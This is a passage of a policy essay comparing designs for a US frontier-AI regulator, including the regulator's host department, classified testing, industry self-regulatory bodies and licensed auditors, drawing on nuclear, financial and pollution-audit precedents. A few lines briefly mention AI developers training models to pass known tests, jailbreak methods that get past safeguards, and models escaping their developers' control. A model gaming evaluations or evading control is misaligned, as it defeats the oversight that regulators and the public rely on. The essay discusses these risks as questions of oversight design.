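Carrigan also studied one mixed agency in depth, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore oil drilling. It was created to fix problems caused by splitting the work between two agencies. Before 1982, one Interior Department agency sold offshore leases while another, the Geological Survey, supervised the leases and collected the government's royalties. The two fought over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and neglected other tasks. The Geological Survey, a scientific agency, was bad at collecting royalties, which cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. Interior Secretary James Watt therefore put leasing, safety and royalties into one new agency.

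In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and released several million barrels of oil. Investigators had already found that royalty staff at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) accepted gifts from oil companies, and they soon reported that staff in a Louisiana office had accepted meals and tickets to sporting events. Politicians who had generally praised the agency now blamed its design, according to a Cato Institute review of Carrigan's work. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said that the agency's three missions conflicted, and by October 2011 he had divided them among three offices.

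Carrigan found little sign that royalties had weakened the MMS's safety work, even though more drilling meant more royalties. The royalty staff were mostly near Denver, far from the Gulf, and had different skills and computer systems. Congress had complained far more about how the MMS collected money than about how it regulated drilling. If the agency had put revenue first, one would expect the opposite. The agency could keep some rental income, which critics objected to, but this rent came only from leases that were not yet producing oil, and Congress fixed the amount in advance.

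Conflict between leasing and safety is more plausible, because the staff responsible for each worked closely together, but much of the pressure came from outside the agency. A 1995 law cut royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and a 2006 law made the agency offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Over the same period, Congress held no hearings focused on the agency's safety regulation. Carrigan doubts that a regulator with safety as its only mission would have behaved very differently. Later events give him some support. The new safety bureau tightened its rules on well control in 2016 and loosened them in 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling.

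He also warns that breaking up the agency could revive the failures that led to its creation. The Interior Department's plan said that the new offices would need "close program coordination". The distance between Denver and the Gulf had already kept royalties from distorting safety decisions, but it had also made it harder for auditors to get the production data they needed. Carrigan and Poole conclude that office locations, staff backgrounds and shared systems can strengthen or undo what the formal structure was meant to achieve.

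### Taking promotion away

Congress has twice removed a duty to promote an industry from the agency that regulated its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and by the early 1970s critics had spent years arguing that its safety rules were too weak. A 1974 law gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Carrigan notes in the book version of *Structured to Fail?* that Japan made a similar change after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Its nuclear inspectors had worked inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

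The American split did not change the regulator's habits at once. Many of the NRC's first staff came from the old commission. A presidential inquiry into the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated.

Congress gave the FAA a duty to promote aviation in 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the agency of being too lenient with a fast-growing airline. Congress removed the duty that October, but the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they intended only to address a public perception of conflict, not to change how the FAA worked. The law still required the agency to encourage the development of civil aeronautics. Removing a duty to promote an industry does not guarantee that a regulator will keep its distance from that industry, as the certification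 of the 737 MAX later showed.

### The NRC moves the other way

Since 2024 politicians have been pushing the NRC back towards helping the industry. The ADVANCE Act, which Joe Biden signed that July, required the commission to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear power or its benefits, as quoted by the NRC. In the old statement, the commission promised "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement*. In the new one, announced in January 2025, it says that it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology (NRC 2025).

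Donald Trump went further that May. His executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), says that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". It sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050 and gives the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The deadlines are enforced by a cap on the hourly fees the commission can charge, so it loses income if it takes too long. The order also calls for staff cuts outside priority areas such as licensing new reactors, and reduces the expert committee on reactor safety to the minimum the law requires.

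A serious argument for the order is that a regulator looking only at reactor accidents will ignore the harm from the coal or gas plants that run instead. By the order's count, only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. An AI regulator could likewise ignore the harm of delaying a model that would have sped up medical research. But officials can weigh that harm without having a growth target. Congress had restricted how the NRC regulates by telling it to avoid unnecessary limits, and the order turned this restriction into a goal.

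The commission's leaders changed as well. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and the first commissioner fired since the NRC opened in 1975 (Washington Examiner, *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Michigan Public, 2025, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The commission's top career manager left the same month, and a Republican commissioner resigned in August. When Trump made Ho Nieh chairman in January 2026, ten senior staff posts still had no permanent appointee (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *With a New Chair and Full Commission*). Nieh has defended the commission's independence while arguing that licensing must speed up to meet soaring demand for electricity (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not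 mean isolation'*).

So far the results are mostly new rules. The first major reactor rule under the order became final in October 2026. It lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors, though they must still prove that their own design is safe and explain how it differs from the demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The commission has also dropped a plan to let its rules on aircraft impacts expire, according to Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026).

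A more controversial July proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and rely on fixed thresholds. In a September letter (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 rulemakings under way. They asked what evidence would make the NRC restore a requirement it had removed, and requested written objections from its staff. Ten days later, GAO's *Nuclear Power* called for a better assessment of the commission's staffing needs because many more applications are expected.

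Nobody can yet tell whether the new mission has made reactors less safe. Faster licences will show up in the commission's statistics within a year or two, but serious accidents are so rare that an increase in risk could go undetected for decades. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the same imbalance arises when one goal is easier to measure than another, and an AI regulator with a promotional mission would have it too.

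### Where should an AI regulator live?

A host department gives a new office expertise but also exposes it to the department's other goals. Some members of the House Science Committee have considered moving CAISI out of Commerce, two people familiar with the talks told Transformer. The bill the committee advanced in June would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into its own agency within the department.

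| Host | Expertise it brings | Mission that would compete |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Measurement science, export controls, CAISI's existing staff | Economic growth and exports |
| Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers, nuclear secrets | Using AI for research, and powering data centres |
| Defense | Cyber-attack, weapons, military uses of AI | Getting the most capable models for itself |
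| State | Treaties and international negotiation | Good relations and bargaining with other governments |
| New agency | None at first | None at first, though politicians can add one |

Commerce would be the least disruptive choice, but it has a clear conflict of interest. Its stated mission is to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities", and since 2025 it has run a programme to sell American AI abroad. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who decides whether to suspend a dangerous model would also be responsible for those sales. The 2025 change in CAISI's name and focus shows how easily a secretary can favour commercial interests.

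The Energy Department may have the best technical resources, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put it in charge of testing. Its scientists already work on classified questions about weapons that most AI companies cannot legally study alone. However, it has supercomputing agreements with AI companies, so it would be regulating its own partners. It also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear energy.

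The Defense Department knows more than any other department about how a hostile state might use a model, but it is also a customer of the companies it would regulate. If it had controlled the release of models during its contract dispute with Anthropic in February, Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse the department's terms.

The State Department could help American testers agree on standards with Britain or the EU, and it has experience with arms-control inspections. But it has few engineers, and its officials might be tempted to bargain with a finding about a foreign company's model.

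A new agency would start without these conflicts, but it would need years to acquire laboratories, secure rooms and staff with security clearances. It could also acquire a second mission later, even if it were independent of any department, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did.

Congress should probably keep testing, standards and incident reports together, wherever it puts them, because these tasks help each other, and it should probably leave exports and investment out. If the office stays in Commerce, it could have its own building, budget and head, and use the Energy Department's laboratories for secret tests. The law could also require the office to publish its safety finding before any other official weighs the economic benefits of a release, so that a Secretary who chose growth over safety would at least have to do so openly.

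### What secret testing can do

Some national security work, such as testing whether a model helps terrorists build a weapon, is ordinary safety work, although it involves secrets. Helping the United States stay ahead of China, or giving its armed forces better tools, is a separate mission that can conflict with safety. A regulator with that mission might examine foreign models closely and treat American ones leniently. CAISI's published assessments since June fit this pattern, although its unpublished tests cover American models too.

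Classified testing lets officials check for risks that outsiders cannot assess. Government scientists can recognise when a chatbot gives away important nuclear weapons secrets, but university researchers cannot, because they don't know the secrets. In 2024 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret setting. The agency and Anthropic later built a filter that distinguished dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early tests. Intelligence agencies also know which methods foreign hackers are using now, so they can test whether a model would make those attacks easier.

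Security agencies sometimes conceal a danger so that they can exploit it. The National Security Agency (NSA) knew for years about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying instead of reporting it. Someone stole and leaked the agency's attack tool, and in May 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An agency that discovered an unusual hacking ability in an AI model would similarly have to choose between telling the developer to fix it and quietly exploiting it.

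Secrecy also makes such choices hard to check. Outside scientists cannot repeat a classified test or notice that its method was poor. A developer may learn that its model failed but not why, and most members of Congress will not see the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues warn that security classifications spread when nobody defines their limits in advance. They also point out that an office with early access to every developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for foreign spies, so it cannot publish everything.

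### Publishing in tiers

Nguyen and colleagues propose a three-level split between public ratings and restricted details, and they want it in place before the first classified finding. Suppose testers discover that a model can break into hospital networks.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Public rating | Everyone | The model poses a high cyber risk and needs stronger safeguards |
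| Confidential finding | The developer | Which safeguards failed, and the requests that got past them |
| Classified details | Cleared officials | Which real systems are exposed, and how foreign hackers could attack them |

The developer could then start repairs without a clearance, and hospitals would know to be careful. The public rating would give attackers a small hint, but developers already publish similar warnings about their own models.

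If testers publish only a rating, the public still has to trust them. Officials could move embarrassing facts into the classified tier, or give a favoured company a good rating that nobody outside can check. Congress could require a written reason and a review date for each finding that testers withhold. It could also let a second team with security clearances, at GAO for instance, repeat a sample of the tests. Britain's AISI might do the same for some models, since the two countries already share intelligence. Neither government could then easily hide a result that the other had also found.

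## Would a supervised private body or licensed auditors do better?

A second government team can catch a bad test, but it may answer to the same president as the first and have the same trouble paying engineers. Some people would therefore give much of the work to private organisations. One option is a single industry-funded self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that writes rules for all frontier developers. The other is licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) that compete to check the developers.

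### Brokers and power companies

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises it. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join, so expulsion can put a firm out of business.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, shows how members can capture a supervised private body. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many large Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC found in 1996 that the association had failed to police its dealers and let them influence it too much. The association had to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board.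 Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because they had the dealers' quotes, but outsiders have no comparable data on what AI developers do with unreleased models.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. Its standards were voluntary until Congress made them binding, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), after a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people. NERC can work quickly under pressure. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged a California substation, FERC gave it 90 days to propose a standard on physical security, and it met the deadline. It was much slower on cold weather. Power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, and NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Binding standards came only in 2021, after another freeze caused blackouts in which more than 200 Texans died.

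An industry body can write a technical rule in weeks, but it seems to do so only when somebody outside the industry demands it.

### The proposals of 2026

On June 25, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization". A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise the organization, and its board would include independent directors and industry representatives. At first, outside auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own safety plan. Once common standards existed, the auditors would test models against them. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as voluntary.

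Google's proposed terms for these audits favour developers. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan repairs before a report became final, and the new body would receive the final report in confidence. Each term has a reasonable purpose, such as protecting trade secrets, but together they could leave the public, and perhaps even the regulator, unaware of what the auditors first found.

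In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a standards body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, and most of its money would come from industry. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Developers would help design the first tests, and the body would later build its own secret ones so that companies can't train their models to pass. Hassabis hoped the body would be operating "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

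Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). According to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a summary for a Chinese financial news site, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX had publicly praised Hassabis's version, but officials had not decided what Bessent's body would test or what the SEC would do. The administration later circulated a draft executive order to create an SRO, but the order stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*), so Hassabis's year-end target looks out of reach.

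An order could not have made an SRO's membership compulsory or its rules binding anyway, because that would need a statute. Thomas, who had proposed an SRO in April, thinks the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version and protect its members from antitrust suits.

### Who could capture Thomas's version?

Thomas's design is the most detailed of these proposals. Every company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations would have to follow the SRO's rules. American developers would elect the board's industry governors, and foreign developers would have no vote. Independent governors, with no material business ties to any member, would outnumber industry governors by two or three. For comparison, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.

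The supervisor would be a separate Commerce Department office built around CAISI's testing staff. Every rule would need its approval, and it could demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. FERC can order NERC to propose a standard but can't impose its own, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. A developer that lost an enforcement case could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

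| Part | Who might capture it | How | Thomas's safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Established developers | Set a threshold that burdens new rivals or leaves them without a vote | The supervisor sets the threshold |
| Industry seats | The largest developers | Vote together | Elections instead of one seat per company |
| Independent seats | Industry governors | Reject candidates they expect to be strict | Independent governors must also approve each candidate |
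| Rules | Developers, or the president's party | Write weak rules, or have the supervisor rewrite strong ones | Deadlines for the SRO, and limits and court review for the supervisor |
| Inspections | Developers | Settle cases on easy terms | The supervisor can enforce the rules itself |
| Appeals | The president's party | Reverse a decision against a favoured company | Appeal to a federal court |

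The rule for choosing independent governors would let the industry block any candidate. Each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the independent ones, so on a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could reject anyone. Suppose the twelve independent governors served staggered six-year terms, with two leaving each year. If the industry rejected every replacement, the board would be tied at ten each after one year, and industry governors would outnumber independent ones ten to eight after two. Congress could prevent this by letting independent governors stay until their successors take office.

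Even a full board can undergo what Nguyen and colleagues call "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest slowly move it away from public priorities. For example, a professor might count as independent while hoping for a research grant from a member company.

Thomas argues that rivalry would help with enforcement. A rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company would usually want the SRO to enforce it. This could work for a test that costs one company much more than another, but it would work less well for a rule that slowed every developer equally, since they would all gain from weak enforcement.

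His best idea for resisting capture may be the smaller proposal that each developer appoint safety officers, who would form a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The SRO could license the officers, so one who lost a job for refusing to approve a model would still have a credential that other employers recognised.

### Why the government keeps taking control

The Constitution limits how much power Congress may give to private organisations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission approved them. Under the resulting principle, called the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate an industry but must remain subordinate to public officials.

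Courts have recently tested this kind of design in horse racing. Congress created a private authority in 2020 to write national racing rules under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court ruled against the law in 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules, and Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected that the authority could still investigate and punish people without enough FTC control. Other appeals courts disagreed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the appeals courts. Thomas's design answers both objections because the supervisor could edit rules and enforce them directly.

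*Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how the government also gained more control over the securities industry's self-regulators. The 1934 securities law left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep its "shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". A 1938 law extended this approach to dealers outside the exchanges. After decades of gaps in self-regulation, Congress in 1975 made more of the self-regulators' rules and punishments subject to SEC approval or review, and strengthened the SEC's power to change their rules.

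In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power over a company and would probably face the same objection.

Frazier concludes that the legal remedy undermines the reason for having an SRO, because loose supervision risks a lawsuit and strict supervision brings back the approvals and appeals that make agencies slow. Supervision does slow an SRO, but less than this suggests. The SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, while OSHA needed 39 months on average to finish a rule it had already proposed. Still, 240 days is long enough for a new generation of models to appear.

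In an article published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier proposes splitting the work among several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would set common minimum standards, and only government officials could punish a company or stop a model. Each body would then be supervised by people who know the hazard it covers. But a single model can pose all these hazards at once, no existing department specialises in models that escape their developers' control, and there may be too few testers to staff several bodies well.

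### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require two kinds of private check. The largest developers would need both.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
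| Question | Did the developer follow its safety plan? | Are the plan and the developer's safeguards adequate? |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who licenses | Nobody | The Under Secretary for AI Security, who can also revoke the licence |
| Who pays | The developer, but payment may not depend on the result | Left open, though IVOs must disclose their funding |
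| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which passes on a redacted copy | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |

Sending the IVO's report to both at once clearly improves on Google's plan, because a developer cannot negotiate to have findings removed first. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO has a week to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check earlier findings.

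A critical report from an IVO might still change little. The bill penalizes failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but it does not expressly penalize ignoring its recommendations. The Under Secretary's rules could require some fixes. Without such rules, the main way to force a change would be an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary, which can be issued only when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

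The larger gap is that the bill's section on verification sets no minimum term for an IVO's contract and does not stop a developer from dismissing a strict assessor and hiring a milder one. The Under Secretary could close this gap too, in the required rules on conflicts of interest.

The bill does give assessors a reason to be careful. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. That could encourage cautious assessors to list every possible fault, which would burden developers but be safer than leaving faults unreported. Lawsuits would add almost no pressure, because an IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. If it carelessly approved a model that caused $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the victims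 could recover nothing from it. The drafters had a reason for this immunity, since few assessors could insure themselves against a catastrophe.

In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Andrew Freedman argues that IVOs would only measure, while elected officials would decide what to do. Freedman has an interest in the argument, because he runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs. But under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That means deciding how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify a small chance of a disaster, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

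States have started with simpler schemes. The yearly audit in the Illinois law resembles the federal bill's compliance audit. The law takes effect in January, so nobody can yet judge its audits. Connecticut's law is closer to the IVO model, but it creates only a pilot programme in which the state approves organisations to assess AI systems, according to Wilf-Townsend. Freedman reports that Virginia has also passed a bill on independent verification.

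A more ambitious version is the "regulatory market" proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required outcomes and license private regulators, and each company would have to buy regulation from one of them. Competition should reward regulators that find cheaper ways to reach those outcomes. This is promising for self-driving cars, where officials can count injuries per million miles and close down a regulator whose clients' cars crash too often. For catastrophic risks, the first clear sign that a regulator is too lenient may be a catastrophe, and until then competition would mostly reward the regulators that were easiest to satisfy.

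### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. The state already required polluting plants to hire an approved auditor to measure their emissions, and an auditor caught making false reports could lose that approval.

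The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants for two years. About half kept the existing system. For the other half, chosen at random, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
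4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, so they were not random mistakes. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than their character.

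The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. This modest improvement came from changing the auditors' incentives without changing the pollution limits. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator made random assignment its normal practice.

The changes were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. For AI, the easiest to copy would be having the regulator choose the assessor and pay it from a common pool. Congress could add both to the FRONTIER Act in a few lines. Choosing assessors at random would matter less than in Gujarat, because there might be only three or four qualified assessors for five to ten developers. It would matter more that a developer couldn't choose its assessor or stop paying it.

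Repeating measurements would be harder. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, but two experts might honestly disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. A second team could still repeat more concrete tests, such as whether a known method gets past a model's safeguards. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would allow this if a different assessor did the work. Bonuses for accuracy should probably wait until testers agree on what an accurate result is.

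Gujarat's plants also had a reason to respond, because the state could punish serious violators and even shut them down. Honest reports on AI models would have less effect if nobody could act on them.

### From credit ratings to the auditors' auditor

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest on a much larger scale before 2008, when the banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid them. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The conflict of interest was only part of the problem, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Honest assessors using the same models would have made some of the same mistakes.

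In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign a rating agency to each complex bond, the reform closest to Gujarat's random assignment. The final law told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board. Moe's theory would predict that a rule threatening a profitable industry could win a vote easily but be dropped when the details were settled.

American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another's work until the Enron and WorldCom frauds. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that registers, inspects and punishes the firms that audit listed companies. The SEC appoints its five members, only two of whom may be accountants, and listed companies and brokers pay its costs. The audited company's board still chooses its auditor.

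In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. They deliberately look at risky audits, so the average audit is probably better. Still, a licence and regular inspections do not seem to guarantee good work, even in a profession with a century of agreed methods, and AI assessors would start without such methods.

The board has had its own trouble with capture. Former PCAOB staff who had joined the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer could similarly prepare for an assessment if it learned in advance which dangerous abilities the assessor would test.

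### Do private bodies escape the president?

The PCAOB shows that a private regulator can still be subject to political control. Congress had protected its members from dismissal, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court let the SEC remove them at will. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017 under Donald Trump, dismissed its chairman in 2021 under Joe Biden, and got another chair to resign in 2025 under Trump again. House Republicans tried to abolish the board that year by merging it into the SEC, but the Senate's budget rules stopped them.

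FINRA is more independent of the White House because the SEC does not appoint FINRA's governors. Thomas's proposal copies this feature. Only the SRO's board could dismiss a governor, and the supervisor could reject new governors but not choose them. He calls this the strongest available protection now that the president can dismiss the heads of agencies. Wilf-Townsend makes a similar case for private assessors, whose leaders cannot "be fired by letter on a Friday evening". Independent testers could also tell the public whether a government claim about a model was plausible, which no outsider could do when the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos.

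These protections work better against a sudden order than against steady pressure. Under Thomas's proposal, the supervisor must approve every rule and the yearly budget, and it hears appeals. A president who wanted less regulation could have appointees reject rules, approve the minimum budget and side with developers, all without dismissing any governors. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons for its decisions on rules and would allow lawsuits, which would slow such a campaign but not prevent it. Courts might also treat the SRO as part of the government if officials chose most of its board, and its governors could then lose their protection as the PCAOB's members did. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors, which carries some of this risk.

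A licence gives officials similar power over assessors. American colleges need approval from private accreditors before their students can receive federal aid, and the Education Department decides which accreditors count. In April 2025 Trump ordered the department to hold accreditors to account, including by suspending or ending their recognition, if they required colleges to adopt diversity practices that he considered unlawful. The order shows how a president can use this power to change what private assessors require. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act could likewise revoke an IVO's licence on the ground that new technology had made its methods obsolete, which would be easy to allege in AI.

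A reader who commented on Freedman's article asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked. Neither a supervised private body nor a system of licensed auditors offers a good way to ensure this. The Commerce Secretary could still use export controls against an AI model that every assessor had approved. A private body can make such an action more embarrassing if the law lets it publish its findings.

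### The case for a public regulator

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency that can, from its first day, block a dangerous model. The heads of two competing developers are therefore backing the two leading regulatory proposals, and neither is a neutral judge of them.

The best argument for a direct regulator is that both private options need a competent public office anyway. Someone in government must judge whether an SRO's rules are strong enough or an IVO's methods are sound, and that takes many of the same scarce engineers a direct regulator would need. If the government can hire those engineers, they could test models themselves, and if it can't, it won't be able to supervise the private body either. The FAA had this problem with Boeing, where about 45 officials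 could not keep up with 1,500 company employees.

A public agency also leaves less doubt about who is responsible. After a disaster, an SRO could blame its supervisor for rejecting a rule, and the supervisor could blame the SRO for writing a poor one. Agency officials can use classified intelligence without first deciding which private board members may see it, and they can order a company to hand over documents without raising the private nondelegation doctrine. In an essay for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, Steele (2026) draws on financial crises to argue that SROs can play a narrow role but should not replace public oversight.

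Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency every advantage of an SRO, including high pay, industry funding and faster procedures, but says it never has. That is mostly right, though bank regulators already set their own pay scales and some are funded by fees from banks. No bank regulator pays an engineer $1 million or can skip the ordinary rulemaking steps. If Congress refused to make those exceptions for a public AI agency, an SRO might be the only way to employ the best testers in large numbers.

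A public regulator can get some of that expertise by hiring licensed assessors, without giving them any power over developers. If the regulator chose the assessor for each model, paid it from a common fund and had its own engineers repeat a sample of the tests, developers would have little influence over the assessor. The president's appointees would still have a good deal of influence unless the law required the assessor to publish its main findings when it delivered them to the regulator.
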